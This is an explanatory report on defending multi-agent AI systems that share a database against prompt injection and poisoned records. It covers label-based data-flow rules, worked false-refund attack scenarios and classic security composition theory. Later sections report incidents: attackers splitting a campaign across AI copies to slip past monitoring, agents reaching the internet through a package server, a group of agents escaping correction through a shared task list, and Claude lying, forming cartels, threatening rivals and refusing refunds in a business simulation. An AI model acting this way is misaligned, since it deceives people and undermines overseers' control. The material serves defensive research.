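CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines several of these ideas. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite it as an example of an agent that writes a program and then runs it on untrusted data. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) add in *AGENTSYS* that CaMeL sends untrusted content to a model that cannot use tools, and that the planning model receives only structured summaries that have passed a policy check. At the wholesaler, the planning model might write a program that finds the delivery date in an email and looks up that delivery. If the email also demanded a refund, the program would not issue one because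 it has no step for doing so.

These designs protect an agent's choice of actions better than they protect its data. The email could still give the wrong delivery date, and the hidden text in the calendar could still change the message to the boss. This weakness matters more when the agent saves its output in a shared database, because another agent may treat that output as fact. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recognise the problem and say a restricted agent's output should not be able to manipulate how agents behave later. They give the example of a harmful response to a user's question.

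### AgentSys and the agent's working memory

Wen and colleagues built AgentSys to address a similar problem within a single task. An agent normally keeps everything it has read in its working memory, so it rereads a planted instruction before every decision. In undefended tasks with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first round, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. Text that arrived earlier was reread more often, so it had more chances to work. An entry in a shared database can have far more chances, since many agents may read it over several months.

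In AgentSys, the main agent never reads outside text itself. For each tool call, it starts a temporary worker that reads the email or web page separately and returns only values in an agreed format, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary code checks the format, so persuasive wording can't affect that check. Further checks apply when a worker tries to use tools of its own.

With the defence, the attack success rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on ASB, two benchmarks for attacks on agents. Most of the reduction came from separating the workers' reading from the main agent's memory, which alone brought the rate down to 2.19%. When nobody attacked them, the agents completed 64.36% of their tasks with the defence and 63.54% without it. That difference is too small to count as much of an improvement, but it suggests that the defence did not make the agents less useful on these tests.

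The format check can confirm that "Thursday" is a day of the week, but not that the bakery is closed on Thursdays. The separation only protects a main agent from its own workers during one task. Once that agent saves the closing day to the customer database, the delivery agent reads it as an ordinary record. A false entry could therefore spread even if every agent in a fleet used AgentSys.

### Rules inside the database

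*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) argues that the database itself should enforce rules on data flow, so that the rules apply to every agent that uses it. Databases already have access controls, which determine what each user may read or change. A data-flow rule also depends on which records contributed to a result. For instance, access controls might let the billing agent read customer notes, while a data-flow rule withholds any result that draws on an unchecked email.

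Summers and colleagues built an early version called FlowGuard. Their rule against prompt injection gives every record a field called "sanitized", which is false by default for anything that a user or an agent writes. It becomes true only after some check, such as a person's approval or a program that looks for a particular pattern of characters. If v is a stored value, o is a row in the answer to a query, and v ⇝ o means that v contributed to o, the rule is

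v ⇝ o ⇒ sanitized(v)

FlowGuard removes any row that breaks the rule before the agent sees it.

To apply such rules, the database needs a way to describe where a row came from. Suppose a query combines the bakery's address record, c, with a note from staff, s, and a summary of an email, e, and puts everything into one row. The origin of that row is

c × s + c × e

where × means that the query joined two records and + means that it merged the results. Because e has not passed a check, FlowGuard drops the whole row, and the agent loses the address and the staff note as well. If the query had returned each note in a separate row, only the row with the email summary would have disappeared. A slightly different query can therefore decide how much legitimate information the rule blocks.

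FlowGuard can also restrict how a record changes. In one example, a new user's status may change only from "created" to "verified", and the database refuses any other update. A wholesaler could require a refund to go from "requested" to "approved" before it becomes "paid". Such rules would stop mistakes as well as attacks, without requiring a judgement about whether text is suspicious.

The experiments measured FlowGuard's speed rather than its resistance to attacks. It added almost no delay to most queries in a standard database test. Its protection will depend mainly on the check that marks a record as sanitized. A program can easily recognise a valid phone number, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph of ordinary English contains an instruction.

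### A refund request that keeps its label

FlowGuard's rule against prompt injection hides unchecked text from agents altogether. That is too strict for customer support, where an agent has to read the complaints. A more practical rule would let agents read unchecked text but limit what they can do in response.

Suppose the wholesaler's support agent gets an email that appears to come from the bakery, saying that a flour delivery arrived wet and that the sales manager promised a $400 refund. The agent saves a summary in the bakery's record: "Flour arrived wet on 3 March. Sales manager agreed to refund $400." This is a fair summary of the email, but nobody has checked whether the email is true.

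The database labels the summary "untrusted" because it comes from an outsider's text, and the support agent has no permission to change the label. In general, an entry is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy source:

T(entry) = min(T(source 1), T(source 2), …)

Here T is 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. The email has T = 0 and the bakery's account details have T = 1, so a summary that draws on both has T = 0.

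When an employee asks about the bakery's account, the billing agent may display the summary with its label. If the agent then tries to refund the $400, the payment system looks up the labels on whatever the decision relied on, finds a 0 and refuses. The employee phones the sales manager, who confirms the promise. The employee approves the refund, and the approval becomes a new, trusted entry. The summary stays untrusted, so nobody can later use it to justify another payment.

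Working out what the decision relied on is difficult because a language model cannot reliably report which text influenced it. The payment system therefore has to treat everything the agent has read as an influence. Once the billing agent has read the summary, it can't pay any refund in that session, even a properly approved one. A new session that loads the approval but not the summary could make the payment. Alternatively, the wholesaler could use Willison's arrangement, in which the billing agent handles the summary only as a placeholder and other software puts the text on the employee's screen.

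The same rule would have helped against ForcedLeak and its successors. Once an agent had read a sales lead submitted by a stranger, the rule would have stopped it from sending out other customers' details by any monitored route. It would not have blocked an unmonitored route, such as the DNS lookup in SalesBleed.

### When a copy drops the label

Suppose a program copies the customer notes into a separate billing database every night. It copies the text, date and author, but its programmer left out the column with the label. The billing database lists the support agent as the author and trusts entries from the company's own agents. In the morning, the billing agent reads that the sales manager agreed to a $400 refund and submits the payment. The payment system finds no untrusted source and allows it.

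Both agents stayed within their sandboxes and permissions. The support agent summarised the email accurately, and the billing agent paid a refund that its records supported, so testing either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The failure happened because the agents shared records and the label that would have protected against it was missing. With private copies, the billing agent would never have seen the summary, because the email went only to the support agent.

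The wholesaler could treat every entry without a label as untrusted. The payment system would then refuse the false refund, but it would also refuse refunds based on notes staff wrote, because the copying program dropped their labels too. Until someone restored the labels, customers would wait longer for money the company owed them. This is still the safer default, since a late refund is usually easier to correct than a fraudulent one.

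A label can also disappear when an agent rewrites the text. If an agent reads the bakery's notes and writes a weekly report for the billing team, the information passes through a language model between the two records. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that their method of tracing origins does not cover agents that work in several steps with outside tools. Newer work follows data beyond the database. The policy engine *Tether* (2026), for example, tracks the provenance of files and of communication between programs.

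The wholesaler could also label everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text. That would keep the false refund from getting through in a report, but the label would spread quickly.

### How labels spread, and who can clear them

Suppose a share u of the notes in a database are untrusted, and an agent reads k notes at random before it writes a new one. The chance that the new note is untrusted is

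1 − (1 − u)ᵏ

If 5% of the notes are untrusted and an agent reads ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is untrusted, which makes the agent's own note untrusted too. If agents then each read ten of these new notes before writing more, more than 99% of the next batch will be untrusted. Once almost every note is labelled untrusted, the label no longer helps anyone tell a stranger's claim from a colleague's.

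An operator can slow this down by having agents read fewer notes, or by using designs that return only a date or a yes-or-no answer. Someone still has to decide whether a piece of information is safe to act on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Anthropic's users approved nearly every permission request. An agent could check instead, but a convincing email might fool it too. It seems better to save people's attention for a few serious actions, such as paying money or changing bank details, and to let agents handle all other work with untrusted text.

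Many shared systems have no good place to keep a label. A customer database can have an extra column for it, but an email, chat message or plain-text memory file usually can't carry a label that other software will enforce. An agent can write "untrusted" in the text, but the next agent may ignore it or leave it out of a summary. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly ignored the owner labels that So and colleagues put at the end of saved logins. A label that only the model reads is like a warning, which the model can disregard. In the refund example, the payment system reads the label, so it doesn't matter how the billing agent judges the email.

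Trustworthy entries can still cause harm. The delivery agent's outdated note about the bakery's back door would get a T of 1, and so would one hospital user's definition of "last year". Such entries need a record of whom they apply to and for how long, which is separate from whether they are true. The delivery agent could have given its note an end date only if it had known when the painters would finish. Cleaning entries before saving them, as Yang and colleagues did, removes some conventions like the hospital user's but leaves others hidden in saved code.

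### Tests with several agents on one store

The Fermat run is the largest of these tests, with 1,000 agents using one database. It tested whether the agents could do useful work under several safeguards at once, so the successful proof doesn't show how much any one safeguard contributed. The run had no outside attacker, so it is also weak evidence about planted text.

AgentSys faced attacks, including some that adapted to the defence, but the benchmarks tested a main agent with its own workers, not separate agents reading each other's records. Its low attack success rates are good evidence for keeping outside text away from an agent that can act, but they can't predict how often the wholesaler's billing agent would pay a false refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to ten kinds of agent, including one that queries a database and one that handles email, and weigh the security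 and usefulness of each design.

Researchers have tested ownership and audience labels with several agents, though against accidental mix-ups rather than attacks. Wang and colleagues had software select which entries an agent could see, and most personal preferences survived. Hu and colleagues relied on the agents to respect the labels, and some agents still followed the wrong person's preferences. The experiments differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, but the results fit the advice to have software enforce labels wherever possible.

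The attacks in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* were deliberate, but they used many kinds of links between agents, so the results are not specific to a shared database.

To test the refund rule more directly, the researchers could send false emails to a support agent and count how often a separate billing agent paid. They could run the test with labels intact, with labels dropped by a copying program, and with private copies of the records. They would also need to include genuine complaints, because an office would soon abandon a rule that stopped every false refund by delaying all the real ones.

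## Why agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

In the refund example, the support agent and the billing agent each did their job correctly, but the wholesaler still paid money it didn't owe. Computer scientists have studied failures like this since the 1980s. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives a short example. One system encrypts a message and publishes only the result. Another system encrypts the same message and publishes only the key. Each system keeps the message secret on its own, but if both use the same key, anyone can combine what they publish and read the message.

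One such example proves that secrecy in each part does not guarantee secrecy in the whole, but it does not show which combinations are safe. To work that out, researchers first needed an exact definition of security.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it means for one group of users to have no effect on another. They called this noninterference. Let w be the list of all the commands that users have given, in order. A group G does not interfere with a user u if, for every possible w,

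what u sees after w = what u sees after w with G's commands removed

Suppose the members of G can create, change and delete a certain file, but must not interfere with u. Then u can never see any of their changes. If the file did not exist at the start, it will always appear to u not to exist, whatever G has done.

The private-copy test makes almost the same comparison as noninterference, because an agent's private copy leaves out everything other agents write. Noninterference is stricter because it must hold for every possible list of commands, while the test concerns one particular failure.

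Agents that share a customer database cannot completely satisfy noninterference, nor should they, since the billing agent is supposed to see the address that the sales agent entered. But Goguen and Meseguer allow a rule to cover only some of a group's commands. The wholesaler could let the billing agent display the support agent's summaries but require that they have no effect on what the payment system pays.

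Much of the early research concerned military computers. If users with access to secrets can affect what other users see, the other users could work out the secrets, so the system must prevent this. Protecting against planted text instead means preventing an outsider from affecting what a trusted program does. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, points out that the same kind of rule can express both requirements.

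### Secure systems that leak when connected

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied what happens to security guarantees when engineers connect systems. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), he showed that noninterference and several related properties can hold for each system separately but fail for the combined system.

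*Multilevel Security*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes a device that makes the problem easy to see. The device combines two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, with a random bit, R, and publishes

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Since R is equally likely to be 0 or 1, L looks like a coin toss to an outsider, whatever the secrets are. The device also sends a copy of R through a secret output.

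Now suppose someone plugs that output into the second secret input. The connection looks harmless because both ends of the cable are secret. But H₂ is now equal to R, so

L = H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R = H₁

and the device publishes its first secret.

In McCullough's own example, two machines process secret jobs. An outsider can send either machine a request to cancel its work. With McLean's numbers, an idle machine replies "nothing to cancel" half the time, and a busy machine never does. If each machine finishes jobs fast enough, the outsider's requests never arrive while it is busy, so the replies reveal nothing.

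The engineers then connect the machines so that each passes its finished jobs to the other. A secret job goes back and forth forever, so one machine is always busy. Both machines reply "nothing to cancel" a quarter of the time when there is no secret job, but they never both do so when there is one. An outsider who gets that reply from both therefore knows that nobody has submitted a secret job. McLean calculates that a malicious program on the inside could send out about a sixth of a bit per attempt by submitting or blocking jobs.

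A third example in *Multilevel Security* is closer to how companies approve agents. US rules allowed computers with a certain security rating to handle information from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but no computer could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. Connecting two approved computers, one of each kind, at the Secret level created a path between Unclassified and Top Secret, which the rules were meant to keep apart.

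The wholesaler's agents form a similar chain. The support agent is allowed to read strangers' email and write customer notes, and the billing agent is allowed to read those notes and request refunds. Neither agent has the dangerous combination of permissions to read strangers' email and request refunds, but a stranger's email can still influence a refund through the notes.

### Definitions that survive connection

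McLean traced the leak in McCullough's example to the two-way connection, in which each system feeds the other, by studying two-way connections separately from one-way ones. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) likewise proved that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and they found a way to preserve it with feedback.

Some definitions still hold after either kind of connection. One is restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990) describes in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, lists restrictiveness and separability among the definitions that hold after any connection. The table gives a rough version of each definition and shows whether two systems that satisfy it form a combined system that also does.

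| Definition | Requirement | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised noninterference | What an outsider sees is compatible with any secret input | Holds | Can fail |
| Noninference | What an outsider sees could have happened with no secret activity | Holds | Holds |
| Restrictiveness | Secret information does not affect how the system behaves towards an outsider | Holds | Holds |
| Separability | Secret and public activity do not affect each other | Holds | Holds |

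So engineers can design systems that remain secure when connected, but doing so involves trade-offs. Separability is simple and strong, but it forbids harmless uses of public information on the secret side, such as keeping a log of public activity and sending it out on a secret channel. Restrictiveness allows more, but McLean considers it more complicated.

Systems with no connection between them together keep any of these guarantees that each had alone. This supports sandboxing agents one by one when they share nothing. A database that several agents both read and write connects them in both directions, so the general guarantee no longer applies unless each part meets one of the stricter definitions. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) develops versions of restrictiveness for systems with shared state and for servers with many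 clients.

A company could make some connections one-way, for example by ensuring that nothing the billing agent writes gets back to the agent that reads strangers' email. That would not have prevented the false refund, which travelled in only one direction. These theorems cover only properties that every part already has, and the program that copied notes overnight lacked the property because it dropped the labels. Anyone checking a fleet of agents therefore also has to check the ordinary programs that move data between them.

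A definition of security can also be too weak to begin with. *Formal approaches to information hiding* gives an example by Wittbold and Johnson, in which a program shows a random bit x to an insider with access to secrets, accepts a bit y in return, and publishes x ⊕ y. An outsider cannot rule out any value of y, so the program satisfies one standard definition of security. But a malicious insider can leak a secret bit s by waiting to see x and then choosing y = x ⊕ s. The program then publishes x ⊕ x ⊕ s, which is s. Agents also choose what to write after reading what is already there, so a rule that treats their entries as fixed in advance could miss a similar leak.

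Nobody can currently prove any of these properties for a language model, because its answer may depend on anything it has read. An engineer has a better chance of proving them for the software around the model, such as a payment system that checks labels. The theory is therefore more useful for designing shared systems than for certifying the agents that use them.

### The argument for AI agents

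*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation quotes this warning and applies it to incidents from 2026. Anderson argues that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, and may have a dangerous capability that none of them has.

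The evidence that agents can be safe alone but unsafe together is about groups in general, and only some of it concerns shared systems. One of Anderson's examples is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the individual tasks did not reveal the campaign. The harm came from how the hackers divided the work, so giving each agent a private copy of a database would not have prevented it.

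The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about shared systems, because the agents organised it through a server they all used. Anderson cautions that agents already looking for ways to cheat may have been unusually easy to influence.

Coordination does not always make agents more capable. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson cites, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that used the same number of tokens. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where acting in parallel leaves defenders less time to respond and one agent may learn from another's discovery where to look.

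Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that each agent in a group can be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, while the group as a whole is not. Suppose the wholesaler has two delivery agents that always stop when told to but also finish any work a colleague has left undone. A manager orders one of them to stop cancelling Thursday vans. It stops, but the other agent finds the unfinished cancellations in a shared task list and completes them, even though neither agent has disobeyed an order.

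In this invented case, the shared task list is part of the cause, because the second agent would not have taken over if the agents had kept private lists. The general result does not depend on a task list, since agents could also hand over work by sending each other messages. It therefore supports the claim about shared systems only for groups whose members affect each other through such a system. The same limit applies to a finding by Shen and colleagues, also cited by Anderson, that organisations of AI agents often behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model.

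*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* traces failures to five boundaries: between the user and the agent, between the agent and its tools, between a decision and its execution, between one agent and another, and between the whole system and its environment. Each boundary should have a contract that limits the trust, authority, capabilities and stored state that may pass through. Crossing a boundary is safe if it stays within the contract. The survey classifies a failure by the first boundary whose contract is violated, and treats later violations as the failure spreading.

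ForcedLeak, for example, began at the boundary with the environment, where an agent treated a stranger's text as an instruction. The false refund probably counts as a failure at that boundary too, because an outsider's claim lost the record of its source and became trusted data, although this happened between two of the company's own databases.

The survey concludes that strong protection at one boundary does not guarantee a safe system, since serious failures often cross several boundaries. It classes shared memory under the boundary between agents, so this conclusion applies directly to shared systems. But the survey organises other people's research and does not compare fleets with and without a shared database. Its scheme also fits text planted by an attacker better than contamination from honest use. For example, the hospital user's definition of "last year" would violate a contract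 only if someone had already decided who could use that definition.

### One bad record and 1,000 readers

Anderson describes another way a group can fail, in which something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, makes many agents misbehave at once. As in MINJA, nothing has to spread from agent to agent. The size of the failure depends on how many agents read the same text and how similarly they respond.

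Suppose 1,000 agents each read one record with a planted instruction, and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it. If they respond independently, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

where p is the chance for one agent and n is the number of agents. If they all respond identically, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 obey, and otherwise none do. The table adds a case in between, with ten groups of 100 agents, where the members of a group always respond alike but different groups are independent.

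| How the agents respond | Chance that any obey | Number that obey, if any do | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually one or two | 1 |
| In ten groups | 1% | Almost always 100 | 1 |
| Identically | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

The expected number of agents that obey is the same in every row, but the danger differs. If the instruction is to reveal a password, one obedient agent is enough, so independent agents are the worst case. If the instruction is to pay a $400 refund, the wholesaler can survive one or two mistakes but perhaps not 1,000 on the same morning. Independent agents are safer here, because the chance that ten or more obey is only about one in nine million.

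Mistakes are also easier to notice when agents respond differently. If one agent pays an odd refund and 999 refuse, comparing them exposes the mistake, but not if all 1,000 pay it. Anderson recommends always running the software that monitors the agents on a different model from theirs, ideally one from another family. This makes the same text less likely to fool both the agents and the monitor.

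A real fleet probably falls somewhere between fully independent agents and identical ones, since copies of a model often make the same choices. Running agents on several models makes it less likely that all of them will fail together, but may make it more likely that at least one will fail. Whether this is safer overall depends on how much damage a single agent can do.

### What a benchmark rate measures

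The 0.1% in this example is about the success rate Anthropic gave for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 5–6% for 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these rates are useful mainly to indicate scale.

If each of 100 independent attempts had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 9.5% of the time, which is more than Anthropic reported. The difference could mean that some targets resisted every attempt while others were easy to attack. It could also come from rounding, because a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.8% over 100 independent attempts. The two figures are therefore not enough to tell whether attacks succeed independently.

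The chance that an agent will obey a particular planted record can differ from the average success rate. An average of 0.1% could mean that every planted record works once in 1,000 readings, or that one record in 1,000 works every time and the others never do. In the first case, a random planted record with 1,000 readers has a 63% chance of fooling at least one agent. In the second, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling them all, and an attacker who discovers which record works can use that one.

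Some texts seem to work very consistently. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a harmful prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs. At that rate, about 960 of 1,000 agents would follow it. The prompt came from a user, whom Claude is supposed to obey, so a record in a database might work less often. This would be easy to test. Whenever a planted record fools one copy of a model, a tester could show the same record to 20 more copies and count how many obey.

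The benchmark rate is also a poor estimate of how often agents will go wrong in everyday work. It covers only attacks, whereas most records in a customer database are harmless, so the rate per record read should normally be much lower. But the benchmark rate may greatly underestimate the effect of a false record that contains no instruction. Li and colleagues' agents almost always repeated a false claim when nothing in the shared memory contradicted it. If the wholesaler's database gives the wrong closing day for the bakery, almost every agent that needs the closing day may use the wrong one.

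### What separate sandboxes still do

The expected damage from a bad record depends on how much harm a misled agent can do, as well as on how many agents it misleads. If each of n agents has a chance p of being misled, and a misled agent does an average amount of damage d, then

expected damage = n × p × d

Warnings and better training reduce p, while sandboxes reduce d, even when the model is completely fooled. An agent cannot reveal a password it has no access to, or upload a customer list without a route to the internet. Anthropic concluded from the phishing exercise that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack, because the instructions came from the user and there was nothing unusual for a filter to detect.

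Sandboxes have also been fairly reliable. Anthropic found that established components, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up across its products, while the failures came from parts it had built itself.

The limits on each sandbox apply to the whole group only if the shared systems have the same limits. A security review that covered only OpenAI's test sandboxes would have missed the agents' route to the internet through the package server.

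Sandboxes make recovery easier too. In Claude Cowork, each session has its own limited access token, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's other access. An operator can then discard the misled agent's sandbox and start a new one. But the bad record stays in the database, where the new agent may read it. To recover fully, the operator must also find that record and undo whatever other agents did because of it.

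Sandboxes are still worth using, but limiting what one agent can reach does not prove that the whole fleet is safe, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. Its article on containment lists poisoned memories and misplaced trust between agents as problems that still need work. For example, a separate agent might read text from an unknown source and pass the facts it extracts to the main agent. This can backfire if the main agent trusts those facts more because they came from another agent.

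### Tests and standards for whole fleets

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 these cards included very little testing of groups of agents. The card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what several agents could do together. The only other multi-agent test was Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses.

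In this one test, a contest between businesses, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in running a business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it trained Opus 4.8 without that material. But the contest did not test whether a false entry in a shared database would mislead the next agent that reads it.

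Research benchmarks have a similar gap. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* finds fairly mature tests for attacks from users or the environment, but less systematic work on isolating agents from each other and on repairing stored data after an attack. It recommends tests that follow a failure from the first boundary it crosses to its final effects. These tests would also check whether provenance survives when an agent summarises a text, and whether the system can recover after an attack reaches its shared state.

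Standards bodies have recognised the risk but say less about how to measure it. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, listed the ten main risks for agentic applications. They include poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to others. The list helps developers decide what to protect against, but it does not set a test that a fleet of agents must pass. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, and Anthropic recommends it for matters beyond containment.

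*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* advises engineers to evaluate how they have combined the parts of a system, as well as whether each part meets its requirements. For a fleet of agents, the company that runs them has to do much of that work, because the model's developer does not know how many of a customer's agents will read a record or which of them can pay a refund.
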